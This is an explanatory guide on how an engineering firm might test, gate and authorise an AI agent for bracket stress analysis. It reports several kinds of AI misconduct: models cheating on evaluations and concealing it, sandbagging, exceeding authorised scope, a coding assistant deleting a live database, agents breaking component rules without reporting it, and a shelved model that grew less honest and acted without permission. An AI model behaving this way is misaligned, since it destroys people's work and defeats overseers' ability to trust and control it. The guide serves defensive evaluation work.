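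For a stress calculation, the firm should worry most about leaks and exploited graders. Test recognition is a smaller concern because recognising a test doesn't teach an agent how to model a bolted support.

Recognising a test can still change how an agent does two parts of the work. It may look harder for a missing load table if the job resembles a trap, and it may be more open about guessed values if it expects someone to check the report. Clues in the files can also reveal the correct verdict. If the engineer has edited the load table of every weak bracket but none of the sound ones, an agent that notices the newer file dates can report "fails" for the weak brackets.

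Suppose the firm now wants to let an agent correct drawings as well as read them. The main danger becomes an edit that nobody approved, such as moving a bolt hole to make a stress acceptable, rather than a wrong number. Testing whether the agent stays within its permissions is a test of conduct, and an agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real work. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports of this kind of failure outside tests, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

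OpenAI's test of this behaviour gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but Astra's result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that people should read the results alongside its findings on test awareness.

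If an agent deliberately underperformed in a trial, the bracket firm would usually lose only a useful agent. Underperformance becomes dangerous when safety depends on the agent being unable to do something. An agent that doesn't get past the lock on the drawing store during a trial may have failed on purpose, so the result doesn't show that the lock is secure. Someone who knows about computer security should test the lock directly.

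### Freshly written problems

New problems are the best protection against leaked answers. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, OpenAI also tested it on vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the model might have encountered the older ones.

The bracket firm can't invent 59 realistic bracket jobs from scratch, but it can make its old ones safer to use as tests. Before the trial, it should give the agent a copy of the archive without the test jobs and any jobs closely resembling them. This is better than closing the archive altogether, because the agent will have an archive to consult in its real work. The firm should also clear the agent's notes before every run.

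To remove the clue in the edited load tables, the engineer can also change the loads on the sound brackets by a few per cent, reissue every document with a similar date, and mix weak and sound brackets in random order.

A new problem may not stay new to the model after the firm has used it. If the firm's contract lets the model's developer train on its data, the next version may have been trained on that problem. New problems also don't stop an agent from exploiting a weak grader, and an unusually tidy problem may be easier to recognise as a test than an old job with stained scans and several revisions.

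### Trials run by someone else

The engineers who wrote the agent's instructions want it to pass. In a blind trial like those in nuclear inspection, someone else controls the problems and the grading. In a small firm, a quality manager could hold the answer key, start the runs and write the report.

Outside testers are more independent, but their conclusions depend on what the developer shows them and lets them publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company's legal team to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change any conclusions as a result, but it notes that OpenAI could have blocked those that relied on confidential information, and it cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. METR wrote the first draft of *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Anthropic then had a chance to review and edit it. The findings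 relied on remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR later published a broader assessment based on much more internal information.

If the bracket firm hires an outside tester, the contract should let the tester report a failure to the person who will authorise the agent, without approval from the team that built it.

Even a well-run blind trial doesn't hide from the agent that a trial is taking place.

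### Grading the whole record

An answer copied from an archived report can match the key perfectly, so to catch the copying, the firm has to check how the agent reached its answer. *Working at the frontier*, a customer story on the website of Fable 5's developer, Anthropic, says that the makers of the code editor Cursor became suspicious when the model did very well on their own deliberately vague tasks, and read the records of its work to find out whether it was solving the tasks or cheating.

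The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews the records from all its published capability tests by hand and also uses a language model to search them for cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks at least some of the time. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the test software for them. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones.

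Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. They also often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

AISI's automatic search misses some cases, so its figures are lower bounds. The institute believes no published result came from cheating, but it can rule out only the kinds of cheating it knows how to find.

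Reviewing the bracket firm's 333 runs at 15 minutes each would take about 83 hours, and 15 minutes isn't enough to follow hundreds of steps. The review can reasonably start with the list of files the agent opened and the final input to the solver, which a script can extract from every run. A run needs a closer look if the agent opened another job's report or gave a stress that doesn't match its solver output. An engineer should then read a random sample of the remaining runs in full to find problems the script doesn't cover.

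Recording attempts to exploit a test separately from successes is useful. *Incident-Arena* uses a language model to score each run for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 counts as an attempt, which includes looking for solution files without affecting the outcome, and 0.85 counts as an exploit. An exploit is successful only if the agent also earns the reward. A bracket agent that searched for an archived answer and found nothing still did its own calculation, but the search is a warning about how it may behave when an answer is available.

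### Parallel running on live jobs

The new jobs done in parallel have no existing answers to leak, and their files contain no traces of an examiner's edits. The firm should give the agent the same instructions and folders as in normal use, and shouldn't tell it that its result won't count. Ivanov, who designs tests of AI behaviour, reports making some tests that are indistinguishable from production data. Live jobs give the firm that realism without any test design.

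The firm can also check whether its own agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. It can give the agent some incomplete jobs and, in half the runs, add a line saying that the job is a test. If the agent asks about missing loads much more often when it sees that line, its good record in the trial may not continue in normal work. If the line makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test even without the line.

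Parallel running is much harder for an agent that can edit drawings. If the edits are real, a mistake during the test can reach the workshop. If the agent works on a copy, it may notice that the copy is missing recent jobs or that nobody else is using it.

In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and left the internet connected so that the model would have a real attacker's tools. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It has since restricted internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happen, and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

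The bracket firm should therefore use a copy of the drawing store, keep it as up to date as possible, and accept that the agent may recognise it. Twelve parallel jobs are also too few to show that unapproved edits are rare. If none of the twelve contains one, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 22%. Lowering that limit to about 5% would take 59 jobs without an unapproved edit, or almost 15 months at four jobs a month. Making the real drawings read-only for the agent prevents those edits from the first day, provided the lock works.

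## Should the agent be approved, or each piece of its work?

Some engineers would assume nothing about the agent and use an output only after it had passed a **gate**, a rule or check for whether the output is good enough to use. A gate is meant to work like a lock on the drawing store, which protects the drawings whether or not the agent is trustworthy. Other engineers would qualify the agent on its record and then rely on its work within a stated scope.

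### Approving the agent

The main argument for approving the agent is that nobody can check everything it produces. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) makes this argument about agents that write software, and proposes that developers instead look at selected evidence about the agent's outputs, its process and the context of the work.

A trial can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to check for. For example, if the bracket agent reads inches as millimetres, the stress it calculates won't match the answer key.

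An agent's trial record shows how well it does a class of jobs, but not whether it will get the next one right. Suppose the agent passes its trial while missing 4% of weak brackets. The firm then knows roughly how often the agent will miss a weak bracket, but can't tell which reports are wrong, because they look like all the others. The record also applies only to the configuration that was tested, so a new version of the language model needs new evidence.

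*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) compares an agent to an outside supplier with "neither a track record nor liability". An engineering office that delivers a bad model may lose the client or have to pay for the damage. An agent faces neither consequence, so the client has less reason to assume that the work was done carefully.

### Checking each output

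An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the opposite approach as "box it in and prove it". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) takes this approach close to its limit.

Security engineers use programs called solvers to show that something can't happen, for example that no input will make a program leak a password. If a solver finds such an input, anyone can test it, but if it finds that none exists, there is no input to test, and solvers are sometimes wrong. Philipp therefore accepts that answer only if the solver also supplies a step-by-step proof and a small checking program accepts every step. AI agents wrote the checking programs, along with mathematical proofs that the programs work. A person reviewed neither the code nor the proofs, only the specifications, which state what each checker must establish. Philipp then froze the specifications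 so that the agents couldn't change them.

The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 software packages. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, which supports Philipp's decision not to trust conventional tools either.

The big advantage of approving each piece of work is that the agent's reliability hardly matters. A firm could switch to a new language model without repeating any trials, because the gate would reject the new model's mistakes too. A bad agent would still waste time by producing work that gets rejected.

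That holds only while the agent can't tamper with the gate. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the checkers stopped every attack. But the surrounding tools, which are supposed to stop agents from changing specifications or faking results, let attacks through in six places. Philipp fixed all six, but warns that an agent could still deliberately disable those tools because they run under the same user account as the agents.

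Philipp also concedes that "a wrong specification can be frozen". A gate enforces what someone wrote down, which may not be what they needed.

### A motor that creates energy

Frochte and Schmidt show how this can happen in engineering. They asked 16 language models to build a simulation model of a device from a description and some measurements, a job that a company might give an engineering office. A delivery passed the behaviour test if its simulated curves differed from the measurements by no more than about 1.4 times the measurement noise.

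One device was a battery-powered motor driving a load. One delivered model of it matched every supplied measurement almost perfectly and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. But in one simulated run, the motor took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and put out 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy, which is impossible.

In a motor of this type, the same constant links current to torque and speed to voltage, but the agent had fitted it as two separate constants. Errors in the battery voltage and electrical resistance cancelled out the effect on the curves, so more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. Comparing input power with output power revealed it at once.

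This failure was rare: it came from the smallest language model in the study, and the other 67 models with a motor or similar converter passed the energy check. The behaviour test was also useful. Among the language models that could do the work, 58 runs on the simulated devices failed. In 39 of those, the agent delivered a model that didn't match even the data used to fit it, which a simple comparison of curves catches.

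But six deliveries passed the behaviour test while breaking a rule about which components the agent could use, with no mention of this in their reports. Frochte and Schmidt found the violations only by reading the files. They added the energy check after one delivery made them suspicious. People who design a gate can miss a failure mode as easily as people who design a trial.

### Tan's framework

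Tan avoids choosing between the two positions for a whole job. The framework in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* divides the job into units of work and assigns each unit one of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the arrangement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Produces the result | Every accepted result meets the written criteria, provided the checker works |
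| Calibrated statistical gate | Produces the result | At a stated confidence, the error rate among accepted results is below a limit, and the gate accepts at least a stated share of jobs |
| Human adjudication | Writes a draft | An authorised person accepted the draft |
| Human judgement | Gives advice | An authorised person produced the result |
| Retained conventional tool | Nothing | An established tool produced the result, within the range where evidence supports it |
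| No AI | Nothing | No AI output contributed to the result |

An engineer decides how to handle each unit of work by asking a few questions. If a conventional tool already does the work and AI would add nothing, the engineer keeps using the tool. If AI can't help or isn't allowed to, people do the work without it. If AI is allowed to help but its output can't be used as the final result, AI only gives advice. For the remaining units, the engineer uses a deterministic check if there is one, and otherwise a statistical gate. If neither exists, a person has to accept or reject each draft.

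Tan doesn't rank these guarantees because they are of different kinds. A deterministic check supports a claim about each result, and a statistical gate supports a claim about a large group of results. The two human arrangements guarantee only that the right person made the decision, which could still be wrong.

The statistical gate is much like approving the agent. To set one up, the bracket firm might combine several automatic checks into a score, try the agent on jobs with known answers, and find the score above which its reports are nearly always correct. This calibration has the same requirements as the trials described earlier, and the firm has to repeat it if it changes the language model.

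### Why a sound checker can miss the point

A checker is **sound** if everything it accepts meets the written criterion. The criterion has **fidelity** if it captures what the requirement meant. Engineers can test soundness thoroughly and sometimes prove it, but they can't prove fidelity to a requirement written in ordinary language.

Suppose a firm requires a bracket to hold its pump without bending permanently. An engineer turns this into a criterion that the calculated stress must be below 503 MPa, and a script correctly compares the two numbers. The script will still accept the report whose figure of 10 MPa is wrong because the agent applied the force along the arm. The criterion applies to the stress in the agent's model, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the real bracket will meet the firm's requirement.

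The carbon dioxide simulation that injected gas at the wrong rate passed its mass check for the same reason. Taverniers and colleagues then added checks that compare the input and the results with the original request. All five later runs of that problem passed both the physical checks and the new ones.

Tan suggests tracing each criterion to a clause of the requirement, trying it on test cases, and having someone else derive the criteria independently. An engineer's signature records who approved the criteria but doesn't ensure that they match the requirement.

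Dividing the review among several checks can also leave gaps. If a script checks the dimensions and the firm tells its engineer to check only the loads, nobody may check the temper of the metal.

### Comparing a gate with the existing process

An imperfect gate can still be worth using, since engineers make mistakes too. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the benchmark's tasks and reference solutions as it made itself when building the simpler simulation models.

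Under Tan's formula, given earlier, a gated process is at least as good as the old one if

a + s ≤ q

Here q is the old process's error rate on the same jobs, a is the share of accepted results that break the written criteria, and s is the share that meet the criteria but are still wrong. With a sound deterministic checker, a is zero, so only s remains. The condition doesn't include the agent's own error rate.

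Suppose the firm's engineers get the shape of a bracket wrong in 2% of their models. The agent now writes the script that draws the shape, and a checker measures the result. The checker accepts 90% of the scripts, but 0.5% of the accepted scripts produce shapes that meet the written dimensions and are still wrong. The share of correct shapes rises by 0.9 × (2% − 0.5%), or 1.35 percentage points.

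Tan acknowledges that s may be impossible to measure. The formula also assumes that people do the rejected jobs as well as they would have without the agent. An engineer who has seen the agent's rejected attempt may repeat its mistake, so the firm should hide that attempt until the engineer has finished.

### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on a 2.4-metre segment of an aluminium wing spar with four holes and three stiffeners. The analysis had 17 units of work. In one, an AI model wrote the program that draws the spar, and a deterministic gate checked the result. Conventional tools handled six units, including meshing and solving. In another four, a person accepted or rejected material that the AI had produced or helped draft. In the remaining six, a person made the judgement with AI advice.

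Before using the gate, Tan tested it on 32 cases, 25 of which had a stated correct outcome. Fifteen were faulty versions of a good drawing program. One had a hole 1 mm out of place, another lacked a stiffener, and another used the wrong units. One faulty program printed the correct overall dimensions even though it had moved a hole. The gate measured the shape instead of relying on the printout, so it rejected the program. The gate gave the correct outcome in all 25 cases.

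Claude Opus 5.5 had no access to the gate's code or the good example when it wrote the program that passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If Claude had failed three times, an engineer would have written a program instead, and that program would have had to pass the same gate.

The spar itself did less well:

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Largest change allowed | Limit | Outcome |
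|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress, leaving out the clamped end | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% | At most 469 MPa | Referred to an engineer |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% | At most 462 MPa | Referred to an engineer |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% | At least 1.5 | Passed |

Both stresses were far below their limits, but they were still rising as the mesh became finer, so the true peaks could have been higher than the last values calculated. The buckling factor, the multiple of the applied load at which the spar would buckle, barely changed between the two meshes and was more than three times the minimum. Tan's rule required a result to be both stable and acceptable, and only the buckling factor met both conditions.

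Outside the zone that Tan had excluded at the clamped end, flange stress was highest where the load enters, which the criteria hadn't anticipated. This gap in fidelity happened to be safe because it sent the result to an engineer, but a gap in the other direction would have let a weak spar through. Even the buckling result depends on how the model restrains the spar against sideways movement, which the criteria didn't test.

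The study is a useful worked example but weak evidence that the framework makes engineering safer. Tan ran the workflow once, designed the criteria and made all the human judgements. Nobody did the same job without AI for comparison, so the study can't show whether the framework saves time.

Tan also applied the framework to the records of an earlier analysis of the same spar. Those records described some of the checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence suggests that a person had only looked at the results and accepted them without recording the decision. None of the 22 items in the audit had all the evidence that the framework requires. A firm that believes it already has gates should find out which ones are programs and which rely on a person's judgment.

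### People as gates

Ten of Tan's 17 units relied on a person's judgement, and people often accept wrong advice from a computer, a tendency called **automation bias**.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent it.

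The effect isn't always this large. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. The bracket firm's engineer may therefore miss mistakes in a polished report, because finding one means going back to the drawing and working out the loads and supports again.

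Asking the agent to justify its answer can make matters worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong simulations with sophisticated, consistent arguments. When questioned further, they gave more justification but did not correct their errors.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. This supports the earlier suggestion that the engineer do the hand calculation before opening the agent's report. The paper also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out. This suggests that the agent should supply evidence that takes seconds to check, such as a picture of the load arrow on the drawing beside the arrow in the model, rather than a page of reasoning.

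### Other models as gates

A second AI model is cheaper than an engineer and never gets bored, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Set of multiple-choice questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
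|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the cause doesn't change the problem for a firm that uses one model to check another. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

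The models in that study are now old, but newer work points the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers found for the models' written answers, both accept 3.25%. The second model then catches about two thirds of the first model's errors instead of nine tenths.

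Choosing models from different families didn't help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% of false statements together, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading that activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Because their errors overlapped, the nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these questions too, so a panel might do better on engineering questions with clearer answers.

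The rate of shared errors also varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set, so voting among the models could not have solved those problems. For each of 130 graduate science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, but a firm would still have to work out which one.

Frochte and Schmidt's study provides the closest evidence for engineering. In one task, eight runs using models from four vendors all got the mass of a sled wrong by about 2.5%, and two answers agreed to four significant figures. The agents had all drawn straight lines between the recorded force values, which turned sudden steps into ramps. A client who compared any two results would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

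A model is much more useful as a checker when it runs tests instead of giving an opinion. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) tested an agent that applies standard mathematical checks to simulation code, such as whether the answer settles as the mesh becomes finer. Across 134 cases, the agent reduced silent failures from 42% to 1.5%. But those checks concern whether the program has solved its equations properly, so a bracket model with the force in the wrong direction could pass all of them.

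An unreliable reviewer is more likely to accept bad work if the agent can keep resubmitting it. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds a structural model and another, with different instructions but the same evidence, reviews it. They can repeat this exchange up to five times before a person steps in. If the reviewer wrongly accepted one bad model in ten, and the first agent submitted only bad models, the chance of one being accepted within five attempts would be 41%. The firm should count rejected attempts and send the job to an engineer after two or three.

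### When a gate can replace qualification

A gate can replace qualification of the agent if it covers everything that matters about the output and doesn't rely on information from the agent. A load test of the first bracket of each design meets both conditions where strength under steady loads is concerned, as long as the technician takes the loads from the drawing. The checker for Tan's drawing program meets them for the shape of the spar.

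A gate can't replace qualification when the check depends on the same interpretation that the agent had to make. A script can't determine which way an ambiguous arrow on a drawing points, for example. If the firm wants the agent to read loads from drawings without a load test or a second reading by an engineer, it has to rely on the agent's record.

Most jobs contain both kinds of work. The bracket firm could divide its analysis like this:

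| Part of the job | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the shape | The agent writes a script, and a program measures the result | An engineer can list the dimensions in advance |
| Read the loads and supports | An engineer writes them down, then compares them with the agent's | The drawing may be ambiguous |
| Calculate the stresses | Existing solver | It already works |
| Compare the stress with the limit | Ordinary script | AI adds nothing |
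| Judge an unexpected peak | An engineer decides, with the agent's advice | No written rule covers every case |

Having an engineer approve each drawing is safer than giving the agent the whole job, but it saves less time because the engineer has to read them all. A good record in trials could justify having the engineer read only some of them.

A good record is valuable even with gates, because an imperfect gate lets more errors through when the agent makes more of them. Suppose a gate catches 95% of wrong reports and accepts all the correct ones. If 20% of the agent's reports are wrong, 1.2% of the accepted ones will be wrong. If 2% of its reports are wrong, that falls to 0.1%.

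The firm should also tell the agent what accuracy the gate requires. Frochte and Schmidt retested two of the language models on tasks where they had often delivered poor fits. None of nine runs succeeded with the original instructions, but 13 of 24 did when the instructions stated the threshold. The firm can state its tolerances and still keep some of its checks hidden.

### One-off jobs

Suppose a customer orders a single titanium bracket for a telescope. The agent's record covers aluminium pump brackets, and there are no similar jobs for the firm to sample. Without a sample, the firm can't use Tan's statistical gate or the formula for comparing the new process with the old one. Tan declines to use a guessed probability instead.

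Deterministic checks, human judgement and conventional tools are still available, but a gate made for a single job may not be worth the effort. Claude took 40 seconds to write Tan's drawing program. The gate that checked it needed a 17-clause specification and 32 test cases. An engineer could probably draw one bracket by hand in less time than it would take to build such a gate.

Checks based on general physics are more worth writing because they apply to almost any job. On a titanium bracket, as on an aluminium one, the forces at the supports have to balance the load, and the calculated stress has to converge as the mesh becomes finer. The firm can run these checks on the telescope bracket without writing anything new.

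They won't show whether the loads are right, so an engineer should work those out independently of the agent. The firm can then load the finished bracket to somewhat more than it will carry in service and check that it springs back. If the customer can't allow that test, an engineer should do the whole analysis and use the agent only for advice.

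## What should the authorisation say, and when does it lapse?

An authorisation records who decided that an agent may do certain work, on what evidence and under which conditions. Most people who rely on it will not have seen the tests. Suppose the quality manager who ran the bracket firm's trial leaves, and a month later a new engineer receives a drawing of a bracket with an arm 14 mm thick. The engineer needs to find out within a few minutes whether the agent may analyse it.

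### What the record contains

The record has to state the limits of the scope, including the 12 mm maximum for the arm, because "The AI agent is approved for bracket analysis" wouldn't help that engineer. It also has to list what the agent may do, such as read drawings and run the solver, and what it may not do, such as change a drawing.

The authorisation should describe the configuration in enough detail for someone to check that the agent in use is the one the firm tested. A product name is too vague, because a developer may sell several versions under the same name. The firm should record the settings and the versions of the model, solver and other tools, and keep a copy of the instructions. A script can compare all of these with the running agent before each job.

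The evidence should include the agent's failures. If the record shows only that the agent passed its trial, nobody will know that it once assumed a material's temper instead of asking. Each known limitation should appear next to the check that covers it, so that nobody later removes the check to save time.

The record also names the people responsible and gives an expiry date. An expiry date is safer than a review date because the agent stops working when the authorisation expires, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

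### NASA's use statements

NASA's 2026 handbook distinguishes five descriptions of how people use a simulation model. The bracket firm could apply them to the 14 mm arm:

| Description | Meaning | Bracket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose people expect the model to serve when they start work on it | Stress analysis of the firm's brackets |
| Permissible use | The purposes for which it is formally allowed after testing | Linear static analysis of aluminium brackets with arms 4 to 12 mm thick |
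| Proposed use | A specific application that someone now wants | A bracket with a 14 mm arm |
| Accepted use | A proposed use for which an assessment found the model sufficient | None yet, because 14 mm is over the limit |
| Actual use | What people really use the model for | Whatever the agent's log shows |

When a proposed use goes beyond the permissible one, someone has to decide whether to narrow the use or proceed at risk. The firm could narrow it by letting the agent write only the meshing script while an engineer does the analysis. If the firm proceeds at risk, it could use NASA's risk table, which has columns for whether a risk exists, what it is and why the project is going ahead anyway. An engineer who has to give a customer's deadline as the reason may reconsider.

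A firm can easily overlook how the agent is actually used. If six of the year's 48 logged jobs were outside the scope, either the engineers are ignoring the limits or the firm has set the wrong ones.

NASA's table also includes what each technical review covered, how deep, formal and recent it was, and how expert and independent the reviewers were. Writing only "an engineer checked the results" leaves out almost all of this. None of the five descriptions covers permitted actions, because an ordinary simulation doesn't edit files or send messages, and the firm has to add them itself.

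### What a system card can't tell the firm

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. It can help the firm decide what to test. For instance, the section on hidden obstacles in the GPT-6.2 card is a good reason to delete a load table during the trial.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. A firm that runs such a model shouldn't assume that an ordinary password will keep the model out of the drawing store.

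But a system card describes a model, and the firm uses a whole configuration. The firm can't learn from the card how often its agent will misread a load arrow, whether the agent's instructions make that more likely, or whether the firm's engineer will notice. Much of developers' safety work also concerns far greater dangers than a weak bracket. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes another of the company's frameworks as its approach to "the most serious risks from advanced AI systems".

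The firm also can't rely on the developer for a finished safety argument. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The bracket firm's task is easier because its argument has to cover only one narrow kind of work.

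### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but performed poorly in tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. It had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

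Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against its unauthorised behaviour. Persistence could cause trouble at the bracket firm too, because an agent that never gives up may respond to a missing load table by searching until it finds an old one.

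The bracket firm should therefore never let its agent switch to a new model automatically, even a more capable one. A developer's decision to release a model isn't enough to justify the switch either. GPT-6.2 Astra met OpenAI's standard in November, but a firm whose engineers depend on complete reports might reasonably reject it because of the omissions described earlier.

### Authorisation in stages

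The firm can give the agent more freedom as the evidence grows. OpenAI does something similar with its own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, then testing their alignment and closely monitoring them in internal use, with further protections for release to the public. The bracket firm could use these stages:

| Stage | How the firm uses the agent's work | Evidence needed to move up | What moves the agent down |
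|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | It relies only on an engineer's separate analysis | A pass in every group of the trial, including the 12 new jobs | |
| Full review | An engineer checks every report before anyone uses it | 59 jobs in a row without an error on the "never allowed" list | One such error, or a new language model |
| Sampled review | An engineer checks a random quarter of the reports | | One such error, an unexplained rise in false alarms, or samples that nobody has time to check |

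The 59 reviewed jobs would take almost 15 months, and only about six of the brackets would be weak. Judging all six correctly would show only that the agent misses fewer than about 39% of weak brackets. A good record under review therefore adds to the evidence from the trial's 59 weak brackets but can't replace it.

Sampling also takes longer to reveal new problems. Suppose the agent starts making a serious error in 10% of its reports, and the engineer catches every error in the reports they check. With full review, the engineer would find the first error after an average of 10 jobs, or two and a half months. If they checked only a quarter of the reports, it would take an average of 40 jobs, or ten months. By then the agent would have made about four serious errors, and three would have gone out unchecked.

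When an engineer finds a serious error, the firm should move the agent down a stage and recheck its earlier reports for the same mistake, starting with those nobody reviewed.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. The bracket firm should keep full review for pump brackets because a missed error could injure someone, and the firm designs too few brackets for sampling to save much time.

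### Who answers for the result?

Engineering regulators and professional bodies agree that engineers remain responsible for their work when they use AI. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for American engineering firms, states that the licensed engineer is responsible for engineering decisions however a project uses AI. In Canada, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) states that Alberta engineers' professional obligations still apply when they use AI. Ontario's regulator has adopted Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) as a guideline.

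*Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from PEGNL, which regulates engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, is more specific. Engineers there cannot defend themselves in a disciplinary case by blaming software. They have to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, look for its failure modes and document the results. If the tool's internal logic can't be inspected, as with most tools based on language models, they also have to review any output independently before relying on it.

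Several bodies also limit what a signature can cover. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer used AI to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. NSPE's ethics board judged the engineer's conduct unethical because the engineer had not maintained "responsible charge". Responsible charge means active involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design doesn't count.

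The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors takes a similar position in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Engineers must oversee all the data they give an AI tool and be able to reproduce its output without AI. They don't have to repeat every calculation, but they can't use an agent for work they couldn't do themselves.

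These rules leave little room for sampled review. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026), written for a European federation of engineering bodies, says that approving work is a personal responsibility that engineers cannot delegate to a tool. It recommends formal verification and validation, traceable sources and independent review for any use of AI that influences a design decision. Almost every stress report influences a design decision. Sampling is easier to defend in early design, for example when an agent compares twenty rough shapes and an engineer then fully analyses the chosen one.

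At the bracket firm, the engineer should check the load table before the agent starts, write down the loads and supports independently, and review the finished report. This is much closer to responsible charge than opening a finished report and signing it. Licensing rules vary by place and may not cover a manufacturer's in-house engineers, but the reasons for this practice apply to those engineers too.

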